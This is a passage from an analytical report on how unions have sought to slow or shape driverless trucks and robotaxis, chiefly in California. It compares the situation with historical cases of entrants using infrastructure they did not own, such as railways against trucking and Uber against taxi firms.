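Ride-hail drivers have long lacked any such contract. Federal law protects collective bargaining only for employees, and the platforms treat drivers as independent contractors. Contractors also count as separate businesses under competition law, so drivers who jointly demand a minimum price risk breaking the law against price-fixing. A state can exempt them by authorising and supervising the bargaining. Seattle passed a bargaining ordinance in 2015, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that the exemption didn't apply, because Washington State had neither authorised nor supervised bargaining over pay.

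Massachusetts voters approved a collective bargaining law for ride-hailing drivers in November 2024, and California adopted one in October 2025. Drivers remain contractors under both. A union that signs up 25% of active drivers in Massachusetts, or 30% in California, can represent all of them in negotiations with the platforms, under state supervision. In California, the drivers' allies got Uber and Lyft to accept the law by agreeing to reduce the insurance the companies had to carry against uninsured motorists.

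Neither law gives drivers a way to bargain with Waymo, which has no drivers on its app. Bargaining with Uber could even help Waymo. In Obi's figures for late 2025, the average San Francisco ride cost $2.22 less with Uber than with Waymo. If a union won drivers another $2 a trip and Uber added it to the fare, the gap would shrink to 22 cents. A strike on a Friday night would hurt Uber but also send riders to Waymo.

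Drivers have more to bargain over where a platform sells both human-driven and driverless rides. Uber plans to offer Zoox's cars in Los Angeles by mid-2027, so a California union could ask for a minimum share of trips for drivers, or for a payment on each driverless ride. Uber might agree to modest terms because it needs drivers during the busiest hours, but it would have less reason to agree as more robotaxis became available. Drivers in Austin and Atlanta, where Uber already offers Waymo's cars, don't have a state bargaining law.

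### Rules about remote staff

The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) has sought rules on the people who support driverless cars. An analysis by the California Senate (2026) lists the union as the source of SB 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), the law takes effect in July 2028. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. Companies must send a local technician immediately after a crash or when the emergency services ask for one. Cities can sue companies that break some of the rules.

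In *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer* (2026), the union local SEIU 1021 argued for the bill mainly on grounds of safety and better communication with emergency crews. The bill's opening section also mentions the displacement of transport workers, but its main requirements concern emergencies, remote staff and data. It should create some jobs for technicians without protecting any for drivers.

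A fixed staffing ratio would have had a much bigger effect. GovBuddy's summary lists a minimum of one remote worker for every three robotaxis, but the official digest of the final law has no such rule, so legislators probably dropped it. At $30 an hour per worker around the clock, the ratio would cost $240 per car per day. Waymo's reported staffing in early 2026 cost about $17 per car per day, and the total direct cost was probably between $120 and $175. Unions could therefore make robotaxis unprofitable through a staffing rule, without seeking a ban.

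### Human operators in trucks

The Teamsters have tried to get a similar result for trucks by pushing for laws that require a person on board. The main dispute has been in California, because its legislature has repeatedly supported the idea.

| Year | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A human safety driver in heavy driverless trucks for at least five years | Vetoed by Newsom |
| 2024 | A human operator in heavy driverless trucks, with a later report on safety and jobs | Vetoed by Newsom |
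| 2025 | A human operator in driverless commercial delivery vehicles | Passed the Assembly 57 to 7, then stalled in the Senate |
| 2026 | State rules allowing heavy driverless trucks | Adopted in April, challenged in court in August |

The Teamsters sponsored the 2023 bill, and road safety campaigners supported it. Driverless-vehicle companies and business groups opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). Newsom called the bill unnecessary because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already regulated the technology. In his second veto message (in CARB's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)*, 2024), he added that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing of heavy driverless vehicles and that California was the only state still actively prohibiting them. He also said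 the bill's supporters had rejected several rounds of amendments from his office.

The third bill, Cecilia Aguiar-Curry's AB 33, would also have required the state to evaluate safety data before companies deployed delivery vehicles statewide, according to her office (2025). It went to the Senate's inactive file in September 2025 at Senator Gonzalez's request (LegiScan, *CA AB33*).

A rule requiring a human operator would have nearly the same economic effect as a ban. A carrier would pay about $1.00 a mile for the operator and 85 cents for the software, so a driverless truck would cost far more to run than an ordinary one, and it might still have to stop for the operator's rest breaks. Developers could still test and improve their trucks, but carriers would have little reason to buy them.

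### California's rules and the lawsuit

On 28 April 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that ended the state's ban on driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds. A developer must test with a safety driver, then without one, and then apply for permission to operate commercially. Heavy trucks must complete 500,000 miles in each testing phase, ten times the requirement for cars. The department can also limit a company's fleet size, routes, speeds or operation in bad weather.

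Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August. Both must keep a safety driver behind the wheel, and Kodiak began with a handful of trucks, mostly around its Mountain View office (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). If all the required miles had to come from these tests, five trucks, each covering 2,250 miles a week with a driver and 4,000 without, would need about 16 months to complete both phases. A larger fleet would finish sooner, but even without the union's lawsuit, commercial driverless freight in California is unlikely before late 2027.

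Teamsters California filed the suit on 5 August in Alameda County, against the DMV and other state agencies. Its main legal argument is that the DMV should have done the detailed economic assessment California requires for any major regulation, which here means one with costs or benefits of at least $50 million in the first year. The DMV put the cost of its rules at $5.8 million and used a shorter process. According to Riquelmy, the union estimates direct costs of almost $288 million in the first year, or almost $576 million including indirect costs. The union also argues that the state failed to consider the safety risks properly.

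The union's $288 million cost estimate consists largely of money that developers would spend in California on buildings, trucks, test drivers and technicians. To win on this point, the union therefore has to argue that the rules will bring the state a lot of investment, including some jobs. The estimate looks too high given the small number of trucks in the first tests, but the union needs to show only $50 million in costs, about a sixth of its estimate.

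The union wants the court to cancel the rules, stop the DMV from enforcing them and declare them a major regulation. The case appears undecided as of early December 2026. If the union wins, the DMV could carry out the assessment and adopt similar rules again. The DMV took a year to go from its April 2025 announcement to the final version, so a court victory would probably gain the union a year or two, unless the next governor dropped the rules.

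That governor will be Xavier Becerra, who won the election in November. In March he wrote that "Trucks still need drivers", though Engadget noted that he took this position only after pressure from organised labour. In August, Teamsters California reported that he had promised to reverse the heavy-truck rules. LAist's *Xavier Becerra is California’s next governor* (2026) says he made few policy commitments as a candidate, which makes this promise more valuable to the union.

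Becerra could settle the lawsuit, sign a new human-operator bill or have the DMV begin repealing the rules. A bill looks like the union's best chance. The legislature passed one in both 2023 and 2024, and only vetoes by the governor at the time stopped them. A law would also be harder for a later administration to reverse than a regulation.

### Safety, jobs and the charge of obstruction

Teamsters California argues that driverless trucks are too dangerous to allow without a person on board because they can be 16 times heavier than robotaxis and travel at highway speeds. It also cites a poll in which four in five California voters wanted a human safety operator in driverless trucks and delivery vehicles. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports developers' reply that their trucks could save lives and ease a driver shortage. William Hall,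 the trucking company owner from the Port of Oakland, told Rodríguez that driverless trucks would make it easier to keep drivers out of accidents.

Neither side can yet prove its case about safety. Large trucks in the United States are involved in one to two fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers would have had an average of less than 0.01 fatal crashes over the 440,000 driverless miles that Aurora had completed by June 2026, so even a perfect record over that distance would be almost no evidence about deaths. Records of minor crashes and sudden braking can reveal problems sooner. Waymo's good safety record comes from cars, mostly on city streets, so it doesn't establish whether driverless heavy trucks are safe.

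That uncertainty supports a cautious introduction, which California's two testing phases already require, more than it supports keeping a person in every truck indefinitely. The 2024 bill would have required the DMV to report on safety and jobs by 2030 or five years after testing began, whichever was later, so that legislators could reconsider the rule. A human-operator law without such a review is mainly a way to protect jobs.

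Critics say the whole campaign is obstruction. In *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accuses the union of using safety to conceal a case for protecting jobs. He concedes that the procedural complaint may have merit, but says the lawsuit doesn't ask for the missing study. That is misleading, because the union has asked the court to declare the rules a major regulation, which would require a study.

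Dalton's main example is the union's own history. The first Teamsters drove horse-drawn wagons, and when motor vehicles arrived, the union admitted car drivers and retrained its existing members. But a motor truck still needed a driver, so members could keep doing much the same job. A driverless truck leaves work mainly in yards, repair shops and remote support centres. The union should probably try to organise those workers, but there will be fewer of them and many will work for different companies. The jobs argument is also legitimate, because people who stand to lose their income have good reason to ask the state for time or compensation, even if the new trucks turn out to be safer.

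### Boston, New York and Congress

Unions have had more success keeping robotaxis out of some northeastern cities. In Boston, where the Teamsters have campaigned against Waymo, city councillors proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would require a study of driverless cars' effects and a human safety operator in each car. In January 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City. Taxi drivers and transport unions opposed the plan, and she withdrew it the next month because it lacked support in the legislature. Waymo carries passengers in fifteen cities, but not in Boston or New York City.

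It is hard to say how much of the delay is due to unions. Both cities have snow, difficult traffic and state rules that predate the campaigns, and Waymo has had plenty of easier places to expand. But New York is one of the country's largest markets for taxi and ride-hail trips, so keeping robotaxis out of it protects many more drivers than keeping them out of a small city would.

Congress could override much of what the unions win in the states. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, which Representative Vince Fong introduced in July 2025, would let driverless trucks cross state lines with nobody on board and override state laws that require a person in the truck. In August 2026 there were still no federal regulations and states were writing their own rules, according to Chenoweth. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

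A federal law requiring a human operator nationwide could also help the unions. The law firm Covington (2026) noted in May that leading state and federal politicians had promised to overturn or otherwise negate California's new rules. But a national requirement would end driverless freight already running in Texas, and developers, carriers and the states that have welcomed them would fight it. Federal rules that weaken state bans look more likely than a federal ban.

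### San Francisco and Wuhan

Government decisions can greatly change the pace of adoption, even when the technology is similar. *How Urban Planning and Governance Reshape Future Mobility* (Lin, Dong and Tang, 2025) compares Waymo in San Francisco with Baidu's Apollo Go in Wuhan, which had expanded faster and covered a larger area. The paper attributes the differences in fleet size, coverage and growth more to government direction, policy support, infrastructure and business models than to technology. In China, national economic strategy and ambitious local officials encouraged expansion, while Waymo had to satisfy several layers of government.

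We can't determine from two cities how much each of these causes contributed, and governments don't decide a company's business model. Both cities also had working robotaxis, so we can't infer from the comparison how much faster a government could introduce a technology that wasn't ready. Still, the later suspension in China supports the main conclusion. Regulators there stopped issuing permits for several months after a system failure stranded about a hundred Apollo Go cars in the road.

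Drivers' complaints had done little to slow Apollo Go before that. China allows no independent unions, and officials wanted the industry to grow. In California, by contrast, union objections helped keep heavy driverless trucks off the roads for about a decade (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*). The ban protected California drivers from driverless competition on local roads, but developers responded by testing in other states, and Aurora built a commercial service in Texas.

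### A ban, a delay or compensation

Unions have a better chance of winning a delay than any other outcome, and California is the most likely place for it. The state's testing requirements already make commercial service unlikely before late 2027, and a court victory, a repeal or a law requiring human operators could push it back several more years. Given Becerra's promise and a legislature that has passed such bills before, California is more likely than not to tighten its truck rules during his first term. Federal legislation is the main thing that could prevent this.

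A California rule would do little for drivers elsewhere. The state has about a tenth of the heavy-truck drivers on American payrolls, and carriers can split long-distance trips at its border. On the 370-mile route from Phoenix to Los Angeles, a driverless truck could haul the trailer for roughly the first 150 miles and a human driver could take it the rest of the way. Drivers in California would keep their part of the trip, but those who haul loads from Texas to the border could still lose that work.

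Unions could realistically win compensation at UPS and the remaining union less-than-truckload carriers, where members can disrupt the business and the employer would save enough to pay them. The Teamsters would do well to negotiate it before driverless trucks are common, as the West Coast dockworkers did before containers were. Most full-truckload drivers have no union contract through which to claim a share of the savings. A state could tax driverless miles and use the money for displaced drivers, union or not, but the recent California bills focused on keeping a person in the vehicle.

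A political alliance with the platforms may do more for ride-hail drivers than a strike. A quota like the one Uber proposed in New Jersey, with human drivers providing at least 85% of trips, would protect drivers from Waymo, which a pay agreement with Uber can't do. But Uber's support will probably last only until it has enough driverless cars of its own to offer.

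## Railways, trucks and other cases where entrants used infrastructure they did not own

A quota for human drivers would restrict robotaxi companies on streets that neither they nor Uber own. For most of the twentieth century, American railways, which built and maintained their own tracks, competed with trucking companies that drove on public roads.

### How the railways lost half their share

In 1929 railways carried about three-quarters of the freight that moved between American cities. By 1980 they carried a little over a third. The table shows shares of ton-miles, the weight of freight multiplied by the distance it travels.

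| Year | Railways, intercity freight | Railways, all domestic freight | Trucks, all domestic freight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 75% | — | — |
| 1950 | 56% | — | — |
| 1960 | 44% | — | — |
| 1970 | — | 35% | 19% |
| 1980 | 38% | 31% | 19% |
| 1990 | — | 32% | 25% |
| 2000 | — | 38% | 29% |
| 2009 | — | 40% | 33% |
| 2023 | — | 19% | 44% |

The intercity figures come from Gattuso's *The Consumer Rail Equity Act* (1987), a Heritage Foundation paper opposing new regulation, and from the Federal Railroad Administration's *Impact of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980*. The 1970 shares are calculated from the totals in *U.S. Ton-Miles of Freight*, and the 1980 and 2000 shares from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Domestic Freight Ton-Miles by Mode*. Kansas State University's *Trends in Intercity Freight Modal Market Shares* gives the 1990 and 2009 figures, and the Congressional Research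 Service's *Surface Freight Transportation* (2025) gives the 2023 figures.

The Bureau of Transportation Statistics warns that truck figures from before 1990 aren't comparable with later ones. Rail's share appears to halve after 2009 mostly because the method changed, although the railways have also lost a lot of coal traffic. In the 2023 figures, trips that combine truck with rail or water are counted separately and make up another 10%.

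Rail freight grew from 572 billion ton-miles in 1960 to 919 billion in 1980, even as the railways' share of freight fell. Truck traffic rose from 285 billion to 555 billion over the same period, and pipelines and barges took some of the growth too. Losing the freight that paid best hurt the railways most.

Governments paid for the roads that trucking companies used. Cain's *Transportation* describes federal highway subsidies to the states from 1916, a national system of numbered routes by 1925, and large road-building programmes to relieve unemployment in the 1930s. Congress created the interstate highways in 1956, and PBS's *Freight* notes that the great expansion of trucking after 1950 coincided with their construction. Trucking companies could use each new stretch on the day it opened, without investing in it.

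The railways got some protection from the Motor Carrier Act of 1935, which they supported. It extended the Interstate Commerce Commission's control of licences and rates from railways to interstate trucking. This limited the number of competing carriers, but trucking companies already in business could keep operating, and the law exempted farm produce and firms that hauled their own goods.

Regulation also stopped the railways from cutting prices to compete. In 1961 the Southern Railway tried to win grain traffic from trucks and barges with large new wagons and rates about 60% lower, but the cuts weren't approved until 1965. *Railroad Regulation* (1990), a review by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, cites an estimate that in 1975 regulation covered all railway activities but only about 44% of trucking.

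### Which freight moved to trucks

Trucks took finished goods and most short trips, and the railways kept coal, grain and other bulk freight. In 2002, trucks carried 32% of ton-miles but 64% of the value of shipments, according to *Modal Shares*. PBS puts their share of value in 1997 at almost 90%, which looks too high beside the official figure, but in both sources trucks carry the more valuable goods.

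Distance matters as much as the type of cargo in whether freight moves by truck or rail. In 2007, trucks carried 82% of ton-miles on trips of 100 to 249 miles and railways 6%, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Freight Facts and Figures 2012*. Rail overtook trucks at 750 to 999 miles, carrying 37% of ton-miles against 31%.

At $2.05 a mile, the rate Aurora assumed for its Phoenix route, a truck carrying 20 tons costs about 10 cents per ton-mile. Large railways charge around 5 cents per ton-mile on average, or $1.00 a mile for the same load. But most shippers have no railway siding, so their freight also needs a local truck and a terminal at each end. If these add $300 at each end, rail costs $600 plus $1.00 a mile, and is cheaper than the truck only beyond about 570 miles.

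Rail is also slower. If a load of electronics is worth $200,000 and holding stock costs its owner 20% of its value a year, each extra day in transit costs $110. Two extra days raise the distance at which rail becomes cheaper to about 780 miles. A 20-ton load of coal worth $1,000 costs its owner only about 55 cents per day of delay. Coal also often travels between a mine and a power station that each have their own siding, which avoids the $600.

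Reliability can matter more than average speed. The Congressional Research Service explains that companies holding little stock need deliveries to arrive on time, and that trucks rarely have to hand a load to another carrier. In a 1975 government survey cited by Gattuso, 34% of shippers considered their rail service inadequate, while over 97% were satisfied with trucks.

### Bankruptcy and recovery

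Penn Central, the largest railway in the Northeast, went bankrupt in 1970. This was the largest bankruptcy in American history until Enron's in 2001, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Slow Train Coming?* Seven other eastern railways went bankrupt between 1967 and 1973. The federal government combined their lines into Conrail, which cost taxpayers about $7.7 billion over the next decade. By the late 1970s, bankruptcy courts controlled railways with 21% of the country's track mileage.

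The surviving railways saved money by neglecting their tracks. GAO reports that by mid-1976 the large railways had put off more than $4 billion of maintenance and investment. On some main lines, trains that had run at 60 miles an hour had to slow to 10, and wagons sometimes slipped off decaying track while standing still. The worse service gave shippers another reason to use trucks.

Owning the track was only part of the railways' problem. They also had strict work rules, had to keep unprofitable lines open, and had a network built for factories and cities that had since declined. Gas pipeline companies own their infrastructure too, yet in GAO's comparison they and trucking companies earned returns of 8 to 17% between 1980 and 1988, while railways earned 3.5 to 5.9%. An expensive network can therefore be profitable, but it becomes a burden when a rival can serve the same customers over a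 public one.

The railways kept their tracks under the Staggers Rail Act of 1980 and gained much more freedom in how they used them. They could set most rates themselves, sign confidential contracts with shippers and close unprofitable lines faster. The Interstate Commerce Commission could still limit rates where a shipper had no real alternative.

Rail rates fell by an average of 22% after inflation between 1980 and 1987. The decline was about 44% for farm products, which trucks and barges could also carry, but only 10% for coal. The railways' average returns still rose from about 2.5% in the 1970s to 4.9% in the 1980s, because costs fell faster than revenue. Returns later reached about 7%, and the railways' share of intercity freight recovered to 41.7%, according to *Impact of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980*.

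GAO did not credit the law alone, since the economy also grew strongly after 1982. But deregulation is the most likely main cause, given the timing and how quickly railways began signing contracts and shedding lines. Shippers got most of the benefit. The Federal Railroad Administration cites research by Carl Martland, who estimated that competition forced railways to pass on about 80% of their productivity savings.

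The railways also stopped competing with trucks on every part of a trip. They carried trailers and containers on flat wagons for the long middle part and left the ends to trucking companies. The Association of American Railroads' *What Is the Staggers Rail Act of 1980?* puts the railways' current investment at $25 billion a year, all of it in a network that competes with roads they don't control.

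### Do trucks pay for the damage they cause?

Railways have long complained that trucks pay less than the cost of their road use. Truckers reply that they pay fuel taxes and registration fees. The most common figure, from a 1979 report by Congress's auditors, is that one fully loaded tractor-trailer damages a road as much as 9,600 cars do. A later study paid for by the trucking industry put the figure at several hundred cars, according to the Congressional Research Service.

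The gap is so wide because damage rises much faster than weight. Engineers concluded from road tests in 1958–60 that damage increases roughly with the fourth power of the weight on an axle. An 80,000-pound truck might have 17,000 pounds on each of four axles and 12,000 on the front one, while a car has about 2,000 on each of two. By the fourth-power rule, the truck does (4 × 8.5⁴ + 6⁴) ÷ 2, or about 11,000, times as much damage as the car. With an exponent of 2.5, it does about 465 times as much. Roads and trucks have changed a good deal since the tests, so the fourth-power rule deserves little confidence.

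Neither number is enough to determine who underpays, because much of the cost of a road does not depend on axle weight. A 1997 federal cost allocation study divided highway spending among vehicle types and compared each type's share with the taxes it paid. Tractor-trailers and similar trucks together covered about 90% of the federal costs they caused. The heaviest covered about half, while lighter ones paid more than their share.

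Trucks probably cover less of their road costs today, because the federal diesel tax has stayed at 24.4 cents a gallon since 1993. At seven miles to the gallon, that is 3.5 cents a mile. Tripling it would add only 7 cents to a price of $2.05 a mile, or about 3%. State road costs would add something, but hardly enough to send most truck freight back to rail.

A 2015 Congressional Budget Office working paper estimated the effect of charging freight carriers for the costs they impose on other people, including pollution, accidents and congestion as well as road damage. Truck rates would rise by 19% and rail rates by 12%, and only 3.6% of ton-miles would shift from truck to rail. The railways' complaint about cheap roads is fair, but it mattered more to truckers that the roads went everywhere and that no competitor could close them.

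### What driverless trucks could take from rail

Driverless trucks would use the same public roads at a lower cost per mile. The next table repeats the earlier example, with rail at $600 plus $1.00 a mile, for several truck prices. Aurora's planned fee of 85 cents a mile would save a carrier about 28 cents a mile, and the second row assumes that competition passes all of that saving on to shippers. The last two rows use the discounts that the Georgia Tech researchers assumed for driverless miles.

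| Truck price per mile | Distance beyond which rail is cheaper |
|---|---|
| $2.05, with a driver | 570 miles |
| $1.77, at Aurora's planned fee | 780 miles |
| $1.54, 25% lower | 1,110 miles |
| $1.23, 40% lower | 2,600 miles |

The results are very sensitive to the discount. At Aurora's fee, the railways lose some medium-distance freight, but at a 40% discount, rail is cheaper only on trips close to the width of the country. In *Automated trucks*, the consultancy Roland Berger expects automation to cut the cost of hauling a container by more than a third and to make trucks cheaper than rail at any distance. Driver pay and benefits made up 44% of truck operating costs in 2021, according to figures that Scribner (2023) gave Congress. Saving a third would therefore require software that costs far less than the driver, and Aurora's fee is too high for that.

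*Truck Platooning Autonomous Trucking vs. Intermodal Rail Service* (2017) estimates that demand for rail would fall by about 3%, 24% and 45% in three successive phases of truck automation. These figures depend little on fuel savings, since each differs by less than 1.5 percentage points between the smallest and largest savings assumed. Judging by the title, the estimates may cover only intermodal service, which carries containers and trailers that travel partly by truck. Containers account for over a third of rail carloads but less than a tenth of tonnage. If the 45% applies only to them, the railways would lose under 5% of their tons, though a larger share of their revenue.

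The investment bank Cowen thought that 30 to 60% of rail traffic could switch to trucks or face stronger price competition, according to Railway Age's *Autonomous trucks*. Its scenario assumes that self-driving trucks are also electric, travel in platoons and are in use everywhere. The range includes freight that stays on the railway at a lower price. In the example, a railway competing with trucks that had become 25% cheaper could cut its own charge from $1.00 to 80 cents a mile. It would then be cheaper than the trucks beyond about 810 miles instead of 1,110, and would keep the load but lose a fifth of its line-haul revenue.

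*Will autonomous trucks put the iron horse out to pasture?* (Stephens 2022) reports that one investment firm has gone much further, predicting that driverless electric trucks could put railways out of business. It also reports Warren Buffett's view that BNSF, the railway his company owns, will be around for a century. The investment firm's prediction is hard to believe given the coal, grain and chemicals that railways carry. The 10% fall in rail output in the Department of Transportation model seems a more sensible guide, although that model also leaves out any response by the railways.

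Congestion from self-driving vehicles could help rail for a while. In a scenario in Oliver Wyman's *Autonomous Traffic Jam*, these vehicles fill the roads and a fifth of long-distance truckloads move to rail, adding 8.5 million rail shipments a year. But the consultancy expects congestion to stop growing once most cars drive themselves, and rail's overall share to fall in the long run.

### The railways' response

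Automating trains would save less per container than automating trucks, because a railway already spreads its labour over so many loads that there is little left to save. If a two-person crew costs $120 an hour and a train with 200 containers averages 25 miles an hour, the crew costs $4.80 a mile, or 2.4 cents per container. A truck driver costs about $1.00 a mile.

The saving is larger on short trains, and developers are working on these. Parallel Systems is testing in Georgia battery-powered railcars that drive themselves without a locomotive, and Intramotev has fitted similar equipment to wagons at a Michigan mine. Such cars could serve a customer who ships five containers at a time. Rail unions opposed Parallel's tests, and nobody has settled how the cars would cross roads safely.

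The railways' largest response to driverless trucks is a proposed $85 billion merger between Union Pacific, whose tracks cover the West, and Norfolk Southern, in the East. In their application to the Surface Transportation Board, which now regulates railways, the companies warn that lower labour costs and longer operating hours will make trucks "even more competitive" (quoted in Cannon, 2025, *Rail companies wary of trucking's adoption of autonomous trucks*). A merged company could carry a container from coast to coast without handing it to another railway. These handovers now add time and make it unclear who is responsible for delays.

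Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern (2026) expect the merger to move about 2.1 million truckloads a year to rail and save shippers $3.5 billion. If all of that saving came from those loads, shippers would save nearly $1,700 per load. In the example, rail saves that much only on trips of about 2,200 miles, so the estimate looks high. The companies also have a legal reason to describe trucks as their main rival, because a merger looks less harmful to competition when the market includes trucking.

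Baratta (2026) reports in *Regulators Finally Poised to Review America's Biggest Rail Merger* that rail workers, shippers and competing railways oppose the deal. The regulator unanimously refused to dismiss the application without a review, according to Union Pacific (2026), and was still considering it in late November.

Driverless trucks could also bring rail more business by making it cheaper to move freight to and from terminals. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Union Pacific had signed up as the first customer for a driverless route that the developer TuSimple planned between Tucson and Phoenix. TuSimple later left the American market, but the idea is sound. If driverless local trucks cut the cost at each end from $300 to $200, rail would be cheaper than a long-distance truck on trips over about 740 miles, instead of 1,110, even if the long-distance truck became 25% cheaper. That depends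 on trucks that can handle city streets and terminals that can load them quickly. Oliver Wyman's *Following The Freight* finds that railways carry only about 11% of the suitable freight on trips under 750 miles. They could gain a lot of business there, but trucks are also hardest to compete with on those trips.

### Uber and the taxi firms

Uber used streets that cities owned and cars that its drivers owned. Many large cities limited the number of taxis, usually through transferable licences called medallions, which were often the taxi firms' most valuable asset. Uber's drivers worked without medallions, and from 2013 states began passing rules that made this legal. The taxi firms could not close the streets to Uber, and in most cities they could not get the limit enforced against it.

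Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024), in *Driving the Gig Economy*, measured what happened to drivers after Uber entered a metropolitan area. They linked the tax records of self-employed drivers from 2010 to 2016 with records of wages from other jobs, and compared areas that Uber entered at different times. Because the data followed individuals, they could separate people who already drove taxis from those who joined later.

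| Effect of Uber's entry | No limit on taxis | Taxi limit | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the rate at which people became drivers, per year of Uber's presence | 65% | 78% | 53% |
| Yearly earnings of lower-paid existing drivers after four years | About $600 lower | No loss | Somewhat higher |
| Yearly earnings of higher-paid existing drivers after four years | About $1,200 lower | About $400 lower | Somewhat higher |

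The percentages in the first row are relative to the average entry rate. Entry rose least in New York, where the city couldn't keep Uber out but made access more expensive by requiring its drivers to hold a city licence, take a training course and use a commercially registered vehicle.

Existing drivers did better in cities with taxi limits, even though more newcomers arrived there, probably because the limits had left many people unable to get a taxi when they wanted one. Uber could therefore attract new riders as well as take riders from taxis. These new riders did not protect the owners of taxi medallions. New York medallions had sold for more than $1 million in 2014 and lost most of their value within a few years.

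Higher-paid drivers in cities without limits lost nearly 7% of their earlier earnings, but drivers may have worked harder to keep the loss that low. Abraham and colleagues estimate from reported expenses that existing drivers in these cities drove about 80 more miles a week after four years, though they call this speculative because expenses include more than mileage. Lower-paid drivers were also 6.6 percentage points more likely to quit in a given year, and NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment* (2024) reports that few of those who left took other jobs.

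Uber displaced taxi firms while creating far more driving work than it destroyed. The number of self-employed people and small businesses without employees in the taxi industry rose from just over 200,000 in 2013 to more than 1.3 million in 2019. Many drove only occasionally, and people who had lost other jobs were especially likely to start driving after Uber arrived. Robotaxis would also compete with taxis, but they would not provide driving work for people who lose their jobs, including truck drivers.

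### Telephone companies that rented their rivals' lines

After 1996, entrants in the American telephone business depended on the incumbents' networks. The Telecommunications Act of that year required local telephone companies to rent parts of their networks to competitors. Regulators based the rent on what an efficient modern network would cost, which was often less than the owners said they had spent.

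An entrant could eventually rent everything it needed to provide telephone service to a home, including the line and the switch, and sell the service under its own name. Entrants' share of local telephone lines grew from about 4% at the end of 1999 to more than 18% five years later. Some entrants had their own networks, but rented lines accounted for much of the growth.

The incumbents kept fighting the rules in court. They also physically connected each rented line, so they could make a competitor's customers wait. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down important parts of the rules. Regulators then stopped requiring incumbents to rent out switches for ordinary homes, with a transition until 2006.

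Entrants' margins were thin enough that a rise in the rent they paid for local telephone lines could turn a profit into a loss. If a household pays $40 a month, and the entrant spends $20 on rent and $12 on billing and marketing, it keeps $8. If the rent rises to $30, it loses $2. AT&T was by then a long-distance company that sold local service over rented lines, and it stopped seeking new household customers in 2004. One of the local telephone companies bought it the next year and took its name.

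The competitors to the old telephone companies that lasted had their own connections to customers. Cable companies already had a wire into most homes, and mobile operators had their own masts. Both took large numbers of customers from the telephone companies, so an entrant with its own infrastructure can also beat an incumbent if it has already paid for that infrastructure through another line of business.

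### Low-cost airlines at public airports

Airports fall between open roads and rented telephone lines. Local governments own most large American airports and charge airlines landing fees and rent. Airports that accept federal grants may not unjustly discriminate between airlines. After Congress let airlines choose their own routes and fares in 1978, a newcomer could lease aircraft and begin flying without building a runway.

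Getting an airport gate could be much harder. Established airlines held long leases on many gates, sometimes with exclusive use, and had little reason to give spare ones to a cheaper rival. Four of the busiest airports also limited the number of take-offs and landings.

Southwest Airlines got around this by using less crowded airports, such as Love Field in Dallas and Midway in Chicago. Competitors sued to stop it from flying and delayed its first flight until 1971. In 1979 Congress restricted long-distance flights from Love Field, which protected the airlines at Dallas's newer, larger airport for decades. Southwest grew anyway and now carries around a sixth of domestic air traffic, about as much as each of the three largest older airlines.

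Most newcomers did worse. People Express began flying from an old terminal at Newark in 1981 and grew quickly. In 1985 American Airlines started matching People Express's fares on seats that would otherwise have been empty, while charging business travellers more. People Express had no comparable system for adjusting prices, and it had disappeared by 1987. Spirit, a more recent low-cost airline, filed for bankruptcy in 2024 and again in 2025. Both airlines had access to airports, but that alone was not enough for them to succeed.

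### When entrants win

The outcomes depend less on how much infrastructure the incumbent owned than on who controlled what the entrant needed.

| Entrant | Owner of the infrastructure it used | Terms of access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucking companies | Governments | Open, for taxes and fees | Took most valuable freight; railways kept bulk and long trips |
| Uber | Governments and drivers | Open streets, with few limits on entry | Took most of the market from taxi firms |
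| Telephone companies without lines | The incumbents | Rent set by regulators, then withdrawn | Most sold up, shrank or closed |
| Low-cost airlines | Mostly local governments | Open in principle, but scarce gates | One large success and many failures |

Entrants win when access to the infrastructure is open and cheap and the incumbent can't withhold it. Four cases can't prove this rule, and there are probably exceptions. But the telephone case is strong evidence that it matters whether the incumbent can withhold access, because the same companies grew while regulators guaranteed access and declined when the guarantee ended.

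An entrant that meets this condition also needs a cheaper or better service. Trucks offered one for carrying televisions but not for carrying coal. How much the incumbent loses depends on what else it can do with its assets. Railways could still move heavy goods over long distances more cheaply than anyone else, but a taxi medallion was worth little once drivers could carry passengers without one.

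### Robotaxis need more than the road

Waymo, an entrant in the ride market, runs its cars on the same streets as Uber's drivers, usually at no extra charge, and Uber can't close those streets to Waymo.

Depots are harder to get, but Uber and Lyft don't control them either. If each parked car takes up 300 square feet, including room to manoeuvre, 1,000 robotaxis need about seven acres. If each car drives 170 miles a day at three miles per kilowatt-hour, the fleet would use about 57,000 kilowatt-hours daily. Charging all the cars in eight hours would take about seven megawatts, and a utility can take a year or more to provide a connection of that size. These requirements slow expansion, especially in dense cities, where rides are most valuable. But a robotaxi company can choose among many landlords and hire a fleet-management firm, so no competitor can block its access to depots.

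Governments can keep robotaxi companies out of a market by withholding permits, and incumbents, unions and rival robotaxi companies all lobby over the permits' terms. Waymo has access to the streets in New York and Boston, but it needs permission to carry passengers before it can run a taxi service there. A quota like the one Uber proposed in New Jersey would let robotaxis in but leave most of the market closed to them.

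The 1935 trucking law suggests that restricting entry may not protect incumbents for long. It made it hard for new trucking companies to enter the market, but those already licensed kept taking freight from the railways. Strict robotaxi permits could similarly delay Waymo in some cities but protect it from newer developers once it had a permit.

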